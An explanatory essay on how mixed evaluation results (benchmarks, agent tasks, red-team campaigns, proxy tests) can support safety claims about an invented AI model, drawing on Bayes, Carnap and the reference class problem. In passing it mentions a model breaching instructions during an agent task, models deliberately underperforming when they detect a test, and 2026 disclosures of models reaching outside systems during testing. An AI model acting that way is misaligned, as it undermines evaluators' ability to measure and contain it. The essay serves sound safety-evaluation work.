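# How mixed test results can support the claim that one AI model is safe

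## What is claimed when one AI model is called safe on the strength of its tests?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the results as part of their argument for releasing them. One kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed list of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Another is red-teaming, in which people, often experts, try to get harmful behaviour out of the model by any route they can find. Capability tests measure whether the model could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

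Safety claims depend this heavily on tests because of how developers make AI models. An aircraft engineer works from a specification and can check the parts against it, whereas an AI developer trains a model on a huge body of data and finds out afterwards what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why older methods of safety assurance fit AI badly. The developer also can't look up how often similar models have turned out safe, because there is no population of such models to count. The developer is left with the test record of a single model, which is often mixed.

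Here is an invented one. A developer wants to release Model M, an assistant that answers questions and can also carry out jobs on a user's computer. Its record has four entries:

- (a) M gave no harmful answer to any of 520 fixed prompts. (AdvBench, a widely cited public benchmark, has the same number.)
- (b) In 20 multi-step agent tasks, where M works through a job by itself with software tools, it breached its instructions once.
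- (c) Five independent red-team campaigns by experts found nothing.
- (d) M failed most of a set of proxy tests for a dangerous capability.

A proxy test measures something easier in place of the property that matters, such as answering questions about laboratory technique instead of making a pathogen. Failure is reassuring in this example because the developer hopes that M lacks the capability.

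### Three claims that go by the name of safety

"M is safe" is too vague for these results to support or undermine. It first has to be replaced with a definite statement, called a safety hypothesis. There are three kinds of safety hypothesis, and they differ greatly in how much a test can support them.

One kind of safety claim is a rate claim, such as that fewer than one in a thousand prompts of a given sort get a harmful answer from M. The harm rate is the share of trials, under a stated way of testing or using the model, that end in a harmful result. Kaur points out that this rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. For example, a stricter judge who flags borderline answers will report a higher harm rate from the same transcripts.

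Tests are well suited to supporting claims about rates. A clean result, meaning a test run with no observed harmful results, sets an upper bound on the rate of harm. Kaur gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, for zero harmful answers in 520 prompts. A model with that harm rate would still get through 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer about one time in twenty, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often.

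Inability claims are different. An example is that M cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, however anyone prompts it. Such claims are common in the AI safety literature, and Lee and colleagues use "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as their sample claim. If a red-teamer gets the harmful output and can reproduce it, that refutes the claim, unless the finding is a false alarm. But passing a fixed list of prompts barely supports the claim, and a longer list helps very little, because a model that shows the capability only when given an unusual prompt would very probably pass too.

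Someone may also make the universal claim that M will *never* do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the standard point, which goes back to Karl Popper, that one counterexample refutes a generalisation without exceptions, but no amount of data can verify it, since the next case may be the exception. "M never breaches its instructions" is already false, because M breached them on one of 20 agent tasks. "M never gives a harmful answer to a prompt" has survived 520 attempts at refutation, but surviving 520,000 would not bring it closer to proof.

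These three claims are easy to confuse. If M cannot do X, it will never do X, but M may be able to do X and never do it because it never receives a prompt that elicits it. A low harm rate is also compatible with full ability, since a model that gives real help with a weapon once in 5,000 requests has the capability and still satisfies "fewer than one in a thousand". So a developer who establishes a rate claim and then announces an inability claim has changed the hypothesis without adding evidence.

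### A harm rate and the probability of a hypothesis

The word "probability" is a second source of ambiguity. The claim that M is 99.9 percent safe could mean that 999 of every 1,000 answers are harmless, or that the speaker is 99.9 percent sure that M meets some standard. Either statement can be true without the other.

The share of M's answers that are harmless is a frequency, which anyone with access to M can measure by querying it a million times and counting. But the hypothesis that M's harm rate on a given sort of prompt is below one in a thousand has no frequency, because there is only one M and the hypothesis is either true or false of it.

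Patrick Maher's encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory* (2005) illustrates the difference with a coin that has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, and you do not know which. If asked for the probability that it lands heads, you could naturally answer "one half" or "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which". Maher calls the probability in the first answer inductive, meaning that it depends on the available evidence, and the probability in the second physical, meaning that it depends on how the coin is made, regardless of what anyone knows. He adds that a scientific theory has no long-run frequency of being true, so people who say that evidence makes a theory probable must mean inductive probability. Anyone who says that test results make a safety hypothesis about M probable must mean inductive probability too.

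The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the two concepts probability₁ and probability₂. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), probability₁ is a logical relation between two sentences, a hypothesis and a statement of the evidence. He also called it the degree of confirmation and wrote it c(h, e). Probability₂ is long-run relative frequency. Carnap accepted both concepts and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, treated probability₁ as an estimate of probability₂.

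For example, suppose the evidence makes it 80 percent likely that M's harm rate is 0.05 percent and 20 percent likely that it is 0.1 percent. The probability that the next prompt gets a harmful answer is then the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 percent. This figure reflects uncertainty about which of the two harm rates is correct, so it equals neither of them.

### How a test result changes the odds

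Bayes' theorem is the rule for getting from a test result to the probability of a hypothesis. For two rival hypotheses its simplest form uses odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence is considered, and the starting odds come from these priors. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio depends on which hypothesis is in the numerator, which from here on is the more dangerous one, as in Kaur's paper.

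We can treat the 0.1 percent harm rate from the last example as too high and the 0.05 percent rate as acceptable. Before the test, the developer gives the higher rate a probability of 20 percent, so the odds in its favour are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. M then answers the 520 prompts without harm. Each answer is harmless with probability 0.999 at the higher rate and 0.9995 at the lower rate. If the prompts behave like independent trials, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.77, or about 0.19, so the probability of the higher rate falls to 16 percent and the probability of the acceptable rate rises from 80 to 84 percent.

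The 520 clean answers add so little here because both hypotheses predicted a clean or nearly clean run. The same run is much stronger evidence about more common harms. If the dangerous rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the same prior of 80 percent rises to 98 percent. Kaur's main point in the paper is that a benchmark of ordinary size can provide a good deal of evidence about frequent harms but almost none about very rare ones.

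The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but the prior of 20 percent is open to dispute. In a worked example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, three machines in a factory make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, and the problem is to work out which machine made a faulty item. Anyone can get the priors of one sixth, two sixths and three sixths by counting. The developer of M has no such counts to base a prior on, and a sceptic who started from 60 percent for the higher rate would still be at about 54 percent after the same clean run.

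### Confirmed, or merely supported?

In the first calculation, the probability that the model has the acceptable harm rate is 84 percent after the 520 prompts, which raised it by four percentage points. When people say that tests "confirm" a model's safety, they ordinarily conflate this probability with the increase the tests produced.

The degree of confirmation is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, here 84 percent. Incremental support is how much the evidence raised that probability, here from 80 to 84 percent. Carnap drew this distinction in his 1962 preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, first published in 1950, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation still uses his word "firmness" for the degree of confirmation. He had reason to clarify it because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in the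 book itself he used the degree of confirmation when he put numbers on confirmation, but incremental support when he asked only whether evidence confirms a hypothesis.

A hypothesis can stay probable even after a test result has lowered its probability. Suppose M had given one harmful answer in the 520. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for that result at 1.54 in favor of the 0.1 percent rate. The probability of the acceptable rate would then fall from 80 percent to 72 percent. The acceptable rate would still be much more probable than its rival, so a developer who takes "confirmed" to mean "more probable than not" could say the test confirmed it, even though the result counted against it.

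Conversely, evidence can support a claim that remains improbable. A positive test for a very rare disease can multiply the probability that the patient has it and still leave that probability low. In Maher's more extreme example, one toss that lands heads supports the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row, which remains extremely improbable.

This distinction matters in practice when test results are mixed. A developer can state how much a single result adds to the support for a claim, given some background, and leave the other results for later. But a degree of confirmation used to guide a decision has to take into account all the relevant evidence, which Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. A developer may therefore report that the 520 prompts support a claim about M. To call the claim probable, the developer also has to consider the breach in the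 agent tasks, if it bears on that claim.

### Why M's four results do not simply add up

One cannot combine the four entries in M's record simply by multiplying likelihood ratios. That would require each entry to have a likelihood ratio for the same pair of hypotheses, and the entries to be independent given either hypothesis.

One trial is a prompt in the benchmark, a whole job in the agent tasks, a question or exercise in the proxy tests, and a whole campaign in red-teaming. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour. M therefore has five red-team trials, none of which produced a successful attack. Taken only as a count, zero out of five is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a method that succeeds in up to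 45 percent of campaigns.

Yet a single campaign may be stronger evidence than the whole benchmark. Kaur imagines a team that would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If that team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, compared with 0.77 from the 520 prompts for the pair of rare harm rates. If the team would instead succeed against acceptable models 85 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 0.67, which is weaker evidence of safety. Measuring how often a team succeeds against a dangerous model requires testing the team on a model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The team's success rate against an acceptable model is even harder to estimate.

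The trials also come from different sources. Different people wrote the 520 prompts and designed the 20 jobs, and the campaigns reflect the skills and habits of five teams. The pooled result of one bad outcome in 545 trials, or 0.18 percent, does not estimate how often M fails in use or under attack, because nobody who uses or attacks M draws at random from prompts, jobs and expert campaigns in the proportion 520 to 20 to 5.

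The entries are evidence about different hypotheses. The prompts are evidence about how often M gives harmful answers. The agent tasks are evidence about how often it breaches instructions, but they support only a very loose estimate, since one breach in 20 fits any rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent. They also leave open whether the breach did any harm, since M might have deleted a customer's records or tidied a folder it had been told to leave alone. The campaigns are evidence about whether a skilled attacker with that much time would succeed and, less directly, about what M is able to do. The proxy tests are evidence about whether M is unable to do something, provided that a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real thing and that M was trying. Kaur notes that models can underperform on purpose when they detect a test.

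The four results are consistent with very different models. M could be harmless on nearly every prompt but careless in long jobs, and have a dangerous capability that five teams and a set of proxies missed. It could also lack that capability, and its failure with the folder could have been an isolated mistake. To reach a single verdict, a developer needs an argument for how each result bears on the claim that M is safe. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, with the evidence attached.

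## Why is there no population of similar models to count?

An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash this year by counting the crashes among similar drivers. The developer of Model M has no equally clear group of similar AI models from which to estimate the probability that M will cause a serious incident after release. M resembles different models in different respects, so the share that caused a serious incident depends on which respect the developer uses to choose the group, and few models resemble M closely.

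The reference class is the group in which one counts, and the difficulty of choosing it, called the reference class problem, is much older than AI.

### Which class does John Smith belong to?

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the Cambridge logician John Venn tied every probability to a series of cases. For Venn, saying that someone has a nine in ten chance of living another year means that nine out of ten people of his kind do. This leaves open what counts as his kind. Venn's example is John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do.

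Each added detail makes the men in the class more like John Smith but leaves fewer of them. Venn advised dropping details to widen the class until the benefit of more cases no longer made up for the loss of likeness. He thought this worked tolerably well for people because "man" is a natural kind, clearly separate from the wider class of animals, and insurers needed only a few subdivisions, such as dangerous trades. AI models have no such natural grouping. A small chatbot on a phone and a system that runs a computer unattended for hours may both be language models, but their risks are too different to insure at the same rate.

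Venn saw a worse difficulty when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and that John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but the first implies that Madeira would probably harm him and the second that it would probably help him.

Proportions can also change over time. Venn pointed out that people confuse two reasons for being unsure whether a man will live another year. One is that even if nine in ten such men survive, he may be the tenth. The other is that the proportion who survived in the past may not hold in future. The second worry is slight for human mortality, because people change slowly, but serious for AI models, since a developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the old one could not.

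### Reichenbach's rule and the class of one

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer to the problem in 1949, which is to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Thorn illustrates this in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with the question of whether a neighbour's dachshund has fleas. Someone who knows how often dogs have fleas and how often dachshunds do should use the rate for dachshunds.

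The table below uses invented counts to try the rule on M. "Frontier models" are the most capable AI models of their time, and include all of this developer's models. The last column gives the range of underlying rates that fits each count at 95 percent confidence, if the AI models are treated as independent cases.

| Reference class | AI models | With a serious incident | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
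| Earlier versions of M | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0–71% |
| The developer's other models | 12 | 2 | 17% | 2–48% |
| All frontier models | 40 | 12 | 30% | 17–47% |
| Frontier models that can operate a computer | 16 | 9 | 56% | 30–80% |

The narrowest of the first three classes contains only the three earlier versions of M, none of which caused an incident. Three cases are hardly enough for a reliable statistic, but it's unclear whether 12 are enough or 40 are needed, because Reichenbach's rule includes no threshold. A developer who decides what counts as reliable therefore also decides whether M's risk is 0, 17 or 30 percent.

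The rule has a deeper fault, which Thorn traces to Henry Kyburg. The class whose only member is M is narrower than any in the table. The share of its members that will cause a serious incident is either 0 or 1. The developer doesn't know which, but does know that it isn't 30 percent, the frequency in the broad class. Under the rule as Thorn formulates it, that difference cancels the inference from the broad class. The same argument cancels 17 percent, 56 percent and every other figure between 0 and 1, leaving only the conclusion that M will cause an incident or it won't. Requiring reliable statistics doesn't help, because the developer needs no statistics to be sure that the frequency in a class of one isn't 30 percent.

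Kyburg's remedy was to state every frequency as a range. A narrower class then replaces a broader one only if its range does not contain the broader class's entire range. The range for a class of one is 0 to 100 percent, which contains every other range, so a class of one never replaces a broader class. Thorn argues that this condition allows some inferences it should block, but it does rule out the class of one.

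In the first three rows of the table, however, the range for the earlier versions of M contains the range for the developer's other models, which contains the range for all frontier models. Under the remedy, neither of the narrower classes displaces the broadest one. The developer is left with the range for all frontier models, 17 to 47 percent, even though the members of that class have the least in common with M.

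The fourth row undermines even that. M can operate a computer, and the range for such models, 30 to 80 percent, does not contain 17 to 47, so this class replaces the class of frontier models in general. But it only partly overlaps with the class of the developer's own models, as with the Englishmen and the tuberculosis patients. If M is the developer's first model that can operate a computer, there are no statistics for the overlap, and Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such a case.

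Thorn finds this too strict and thinks it can be reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between the two frequencies, which for M would be between 17 and 56 percent. A puzzle retold in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a reason for caution. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten have paid. Ten of those attending are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if one counts everybody, 10 percent if one counts only Scouts and 33 percent if one counts only Canadians.

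Roth and Tolbert use the case to show that the choice of class changes the answer. But the numbers in the case imply that Alfred certainly paid, which matches none of the three figures. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid. Someone who paid must therefore be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If eleven people had paid, we couldn't tell whether Alfred was one of them. The frequency in an overlap need not lie between the frequencies in the two classes that form it. For example, a developer with a good record on question-answering models may be unusually careless with agents.

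Kyburg also noticed that anyone can construct a narrow class to get the rate they want. For example, M belongs to the class made up of M and every AI model that has caused a serious incident, and the incident rate in that class is close to 100 percent. Most theories exclude such classes by allowing only the kinds that support generalisation, but Thorn complains that they don't explain which kinds those are. Real cases are less blatant. A developer who chooses the class "models trained with our current safety method" after finding out which models had incidents may have done much the same thing unintentionally.

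### The incidents of 2026 as a base rate

The counts in the table were invented, but there are real incidents one might count. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models of theirs had reached real outside systems during tests or training. These disclosures do not provide a base rate, meaning a general frequency from which to start when judging a new case.

The four disclosures give a numerator, but the denominator could be companies, AI models or test runs. The share of companies is high, because these four are among the largest developers and there are few others of their size. The share of AI models is lower, since a large developer trains and tests many of them, and the share of test runs is presumably tiny. The first figure bears on whether a large developer will ever have such an incident, the second on whether a given AI model will be involved in one,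 and the third on how often a given run leads to one. A critic of M's developer can therefore quote the rate per company while the developer's press office quotes the rate per run, and both can be honest.

The count also depends on how hard each company looks. Suppose two companies each have ten AI models, four of which have reached an outside system. One company searches its logs thoroughly and has a 90 percent chance of catching each case. The other learns of a case only when an outsider complains, which happens 10 percent of the time. On average the careful company will report 3.6 cases and the careless one 0.4, though their models behaved alike. If each case is caught or missed independently, the careful company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all four, and the careless one has about a 66 percent chance. So "no known incidents" is strong evidence from the careful company and weak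 evidence from the careless one. The total of published cases across companies partly reflects how hard each one searched and how willing it was to publish.

AI models also differ in their opportunity to reach outside systems. A model with a route to the internet can do so, but a model on a sealed machine can't, however it behaves, so a clean record from sealed tests is evidence about the seal rather than the model. Before using the 2026 cases to judge M, its developer would need to know how many AI models had a similar opportunity, how many took it, and whether anyone would have noticed. The disclosures alone don't provide this information.

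### Would another meaning of probability help?

The probability of a safety hypothesis is inductive, not a frequency, but the choice of reference class may still matter to it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the main alternatives to frequency either face a version of the same problem or avoid it by being too uninformative to guide anyone.

On the classical account, the probability that M causes an incident is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. With two cases, "incident" and "no incident", the probability is one half. If the developer splits incidents into accidents and misuse, it becomes two thirds. On the logical account, Carnap's probability₁ depends on the statement of evidence, so "M is a frontier model" and "M comes from this developer" may give different probabilities. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency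 of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. That set-up could be the developer's whole way of training AI models or M exactly as it is now, and the tendencies may differ.

Subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid the question if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. But then one expert may put M's risk at 2 percent and another at 90 percent, and neither has made a mistake. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it obscure why anyone should act on a probability. If subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to decide which frequencies to use.

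The same argument has come up in medicine, where doctors have figures for groups but must treat a single patient. Jonathan Fuller proposed reading a patient's probability as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023) objects in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misidentifies the difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations to use.

Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic. On this view, M has no single probability of causing an incident. It has one probability given that it is a frontier model and another given that it comes from this developer, and these no more contradict each other than a town's distance from London contradicts its distance from Paris. Hájek thinks this dissolves the metaphysical problem of what M's probability really is, but he concedes that the epistemological problem of which probability should guide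 us remains.

This is a large concession for anyone who has to decide about M, because a release board can accept that the risk is 17 percent given one description and 56 percent given another, and it still has to release M or hold it back. Venn had answered a similar point by comparing two people with different information to two surveyors who disagree about the height of a mountain because one starts from a baseline of 1,000 feet and the other from 1,001. He said that there was no mystery and that they should take more care over their data. But both descriptions of M are correct, since it does come from this developer and it can operate a computer. Hájek's proposal therefore removes the apparent contradiction but otherwise only restates the board's problem more clearly. Its one practical use is to show that a published risk figure for an AI model should come with the class from which it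 was taken.

### Why large numbers of predictions are easier

Roth and Tolbert have a more hopeful result for people who make many predictions at once. In their example, a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. It uses a probability model, here a rule that takes a patient's record and returns a probability. Roth and Tolbert show that, with enough data, the hospital need never be stuck with two probability models that fit all the statistics anyone has checked but disagree about a large share of the patients. One might expect to find such pairs because each patient belongs to many classes.

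The reason is that the patients on whom the two probability models disagree form a new reference class. Suppose that for 600 of 10,000 patients, one model predicts an average readmission risk of 10 percent and the other predicts 30 percent. The hospital can look up what happened to those 600. If 27 percent were readmitted, the first model is badly wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it by raising its predictions for them by 17 percentage points. The correction also makes the model more accurate overall, as measured by the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.

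In general, suppose the two probability models differ by more than some tolerance on at least a given share of cases. The hospital splits these cases into two groups by which model's prediction is higher. At least one group contains half of these cases or more. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one must be more than half the tolerance away from the true average. Correcting that model on the group reduces its error by at least a fixed amount. Since error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and the two models then nearly agree on nearly everybody.

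Roth and Tolbert estimate that if both start out reasonably accurate, the hospital needs up to about 34,000 data points to get them to agree within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. A large health system has that many patients.

Nobody has 34,000 frontier models with known outcomes. By the same formula, even a tolerance of 20 percentage points on 80 percent of cases requires about 265 models, and the result would be too imprecise to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 25 percent one. The method also assumes that the models are independent draws from one stable population, but developers build each model on what they learned from the last.

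The method cannot be applied to M alone, because the group in dispute has only one member. Suppose one probability model gives a 10 percent risk of a serious incident in the first year, another gives 40 percent, and M has no serious incident that year. That outcome had a probability of 90 percent under the first model and 60 percent under the second, so it favours the first by 1.5 to 1 but refutes neither. It also comes a year too late to inform the decision to release M. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that scale cannot remove the problem for a single individual.

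However, M will answer millions of prompts. If two probability models disagree about which prompts are likely to get a harmful answer, people can reconcile them in this same way by checking enough of the answers. This would improve the estimate of M's harm rate on different sorts of prompts but not on jobs on a user's computer, because the population consists of prompts.

### Learning from M's predecessors

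Other AI models are still relevant to M. If we knew that 12 of 40 frontier models had caused serious incidents, it would be foolish to start with a one-in-a-million probability that the next one will. Similar systems can inform a prior without determining it, and disagreement over which class to use is a reason to try several priors and check whether the conclusion holds.

Developers often want to use the comparison to argue that M is safe because it matches its predecessors on the benchmarks and they were safe. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning, in which a system counts as safe because it is "no worse than baseline", as common for AI, and note that often nobody formally certified the baseline either. Calling the predecessors safe may mean only that no one has reported an incident.

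The match is stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous AI model would rarely match too. Suppose the developer takes the 30 percent from the frontier class as the prior probability that M is dangerous, and that a safe successor would match the old scores 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous one would match 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for "dangerous" is 0.90/0.95, or 0.95, and the match lowers the probability from 30 to 29 percent. If a dangerous one would match only 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.32 and the probability falls to 12 percent. As with red teams, measuring how often dangerous models match requires AI models known to be dangerous, which form another reference class with few members.

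The argument also assumes that whatever kept the predecessors safe is still present in M. They may have been safe because they reliably refused dangerous requests, and M may do the same. But they may have been safe only because they weren't capable of much harm, in which case a more capable M would lack that protection even with the same refusal scores. We can't use the benchmark results to tell which explanation is right, because they would be the same in both cases.

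The developer can better support a more modest claim, that M's harm rate on a stated type of prompt is no higher than its predecessor's. It can test this by giving both models the same prompts, without asking what class of AI models M belongs to. The test still requires many prompts. If the predecessor's harm rate is 0.05 percent and M's is five times as high, M still has a 27 percent chance of answering 520 prompts without a harmful answer, in which case the two will appear to match. Over 5,000 prompts, the predecessor would give two or three harmful answers on average and M twelve or thirteen, which would usually expose the difference. No such comparison is possible for the jobs M carries out on a user's computer, because its predecessors never did them.

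## What do Carnap's confirmation functions say about the next case?

M's developer could not get a single probability by counting other AI models, because the result depended on which models it counted. Carnap's theory of probability₁, the degree of confirmation, seemed to avoid this problem. If probability is a matter of logic, we can find it without counting similar cases, and even a hypothesis about a single case can have a probability.

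Carnap modeled his confirmation functions on ordinary logic. "All 20 jobs went well" implies that the seventh went well, and we can know this without statistics. For Carnap, the evidence e implies the hypothesis h when h is true in every possible situation in which e is true. If h is true in only some of those situations, e partially implies h, and c(h, e) = 3/4 means that h is true in three quarters of the possibilities that e leaves open. As Kaneko explains in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* (2012), someone who knows e knows that the actual world is among these possibilities but not which one it is. That person has more reason to expect h when h is true in a larger share of them.

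On this view, "c(h, e) = 3/4" is true or false by logic alone, whatever anyone believes about M. But "three quarters of the possibilities" means nothing until someone decides how much weight each possibility gets. The axioms of probability don't settle this, since they only let us calculate some probabilities from others, and Carnap thought them useless in practice without further rules. He designed his confirmation functions to supply those rules.

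### Three prompts and eight possibilities

Suppose M will answer exactly three prompts, and the only property anyone can describe is whether an answer is clean or harmful. A full account of what happens lists which of the two each answer was. Carnap called such an account a state description. With two options for each of three answers, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions.

A coarser account, which Carnap called a structure description, says only how many trials were clean, not which ones. There are four structure descriptions, because the number of clean trials can be zero, one, two or three. The table lists the eight state descriptions with two ways of weighting them.

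| Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Clean trials | m† | m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| clean | clean | harmful | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| clean | harmful | clean | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| harmful | clean | clean | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| clean | harmful | harmful | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| harmful | clean | harmful | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| harmful | harmful | clean | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
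| harmful | harmful | harmful | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The measure m† gives every state description the same weight. Carnap admitted that this looks natural, since before any trial there seems to be no reason to think one record more likely than another. He believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant the same thing in his *Tractatus*. The measure m* gives each structure description a quarter of the weight and divides that quarter equally among its state descriptions.

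Each measure yields a confirmation function, c† or c*, by the same rule:

c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e)

If M answers the first two prompts cleanly, only the first two rows of the table are still possible, and the third trial is clean only in the first. Under m† the two rows weigh 1/8 each, so the probability that the third trial is clean is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. Under m* they weigh 1/4 and 1/12, so the probability is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

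Before any trial, the probability of a clean answer is 1/2 under both functions. Under c* it rises to 2/3 after one clean trial and 3/4 after two, and two harmful trials would have lowered it to 1/4. Under c† it stays at 1/2 whatever the results. In Carnap's example, 100 of 101 individuals have been found to have a property, and c† still gives a probability of 1/2 that the last one has it. It would give the same probability if none of the 100 had the property. Relying on c† is like being certain that a fair coin decides each of M's answers, so that no run of results is a reason to change the forecast. Carnap rejected c† because a person who relies on it never learns from experience.

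Both functions are symmetric, meaning that the order of the trials doesn't affect the weight of a record. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Carnap thought it close to compulsory, because there is no logical basis for favouring one trial over another when the evidence gives no reason to. M breached its instructions in one of 20 agent tasks. The drawback of symmetry is that c* gives the same forecast for the next task whether the breach came in the first or the last, even if the tasks grew steadily longer and M failed only at the longest.

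Learning comes from the extra weight that m* gives to uniform records, not from symmetry, since c† is symmetric too and does not learn. m* gives every structure description the same weight and divides it equally among the records that fit. All three trials can be clean in only one way, but exactly two can be clean in three ways, so the uniform record gets three times the weight of each mixed one. With 20 trials, the all-clean record gets 1/21 of the weight, and any particular record with ten clean trials gets 1/21 divided by 184,756.

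The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a bias towards a uniform world, which Carnap offered as a logical substitute for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. Someone who doubts that M behaves uniformly can reject this bias without contradiction, though most people would accept it for most things, and Carnap did not claim otherwise. He argued that reason demands symmetry, but his only defence of giving the structure descriptions equal weights was that doing so leads to sensible results.

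### How fast to learn from 520 clean prompts

For a single property, c* implies that if s of n trials were clean, the probability that the next trial is clean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. Martin, Prim and colleagues recount in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) that Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He assumed that history went back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again the next day.

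The economist John Maynard Keynes, one of the rule's many critics, called it inconsistent in 1921 because its usual derivation starts with a chance of success that could be anything between 0 and 1 and ends with a chance of exactly 1/2 for the first trial. These are consistent because the unknown chance is a physical probability and the 1/2 is an inductive one, as with Maher's coin. Carnap's derivation avoids the problem because it involves no unknown chance and only adds up weights.

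After M's 520 clean prompts, the rule gives a probability of 521/522 that the next answer is clean and 1/522, or 0.19 percent, that it is harmful. But c* is only one of infinitely many symmetric functions that allow learning. In 1952 Carnap arranged a whole family of them along a scale, the λ-continuum. If n_i of n trials had a result of kind i, and there are k kinds of result, the probability that the next trial has a result of kind i is

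(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

One can think of λ as a number of imaginary trials, spread evenly over the k kinds, which the forecaster adds to the real ones. The larger λ is, the more real trials it takes to move the forecast away from its starting point of 1/k. With two kinds of result, clean and harmful, M's prompts and agent tasks give these forecasts:

| λ | Next answer harmful, after 520 clean prompts | Next job breached, after 1 breach in 20 |
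|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/520 = 0% | 1/20 = 5% |
| 1 | 0.5/521 = 0.10% | 1.5/21 = 7% |
| 2 | 1/522 = 0.19% | 2/22 = 9% |
| 200 | 100/720 = 14% | 101/220 = 46% |
| infinite | 50% | 50% |

At λ = 0 the forecast equals the observed frequency. Carnap found this implausible, because a single clean trial would then make the next one certain to be clean. At λ = 2 the formula is the rule of succession, and at infinite λ it is c†. To bring the probability of a harmful answer down to 0.1 percent, M would need 998 clean answers at λ = 2 but 99,800 at λ = 200.

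The 14 percent at λ = 200 comes mostly from the starting assumption that half of the answers are harmful, which nobody who has used an AI assistant would make. This makes 200 a poor choice for M, but the reason is a fact about AI assistants, and logic alone gives no reason to reject it.

Carnap at first treated the choice of λ as a practical one. He wrote that a scientist may change his inductive method "just as he changes a saw or an automobile" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). He later wanted more principled grounds. *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* (French 2015) emphasizes the practical side and reads Carnap as a designer looking for a method that is good enough for its purpose, where no single method is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that if experience has to show which λ works, the test of what works needs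 its own justification, and the system is no longer the foundation Carnap wanted. M's developer faces a further difficulty, because finding out which λ has worked well for AI models requires deciding which other models' records to examine, which is the reference class problem again.

Whatever finite λ one picks, the forecast approaches the observed frequency as trials accumulate. Carnap pointed out that this is true of infinitely many rules, so it is no reason to prefer any one of them. The choice of λ can also still matter for safety. After a million clean trials, the probability of harm on the next trial is about one in a million at λ = 2 and one in 10,000 at λ = 200. The gap is only a hundredth of a percentage point, but over the next million prompts it is the difference between expecting one harmful answer and expecting a hundred. In relative terms, a clean run drives the two forecasts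 apart. Both start at 1/2, and after 520 clean prompts the forecast at λ = 200 is more than 70 times the forecast at λ = 2.

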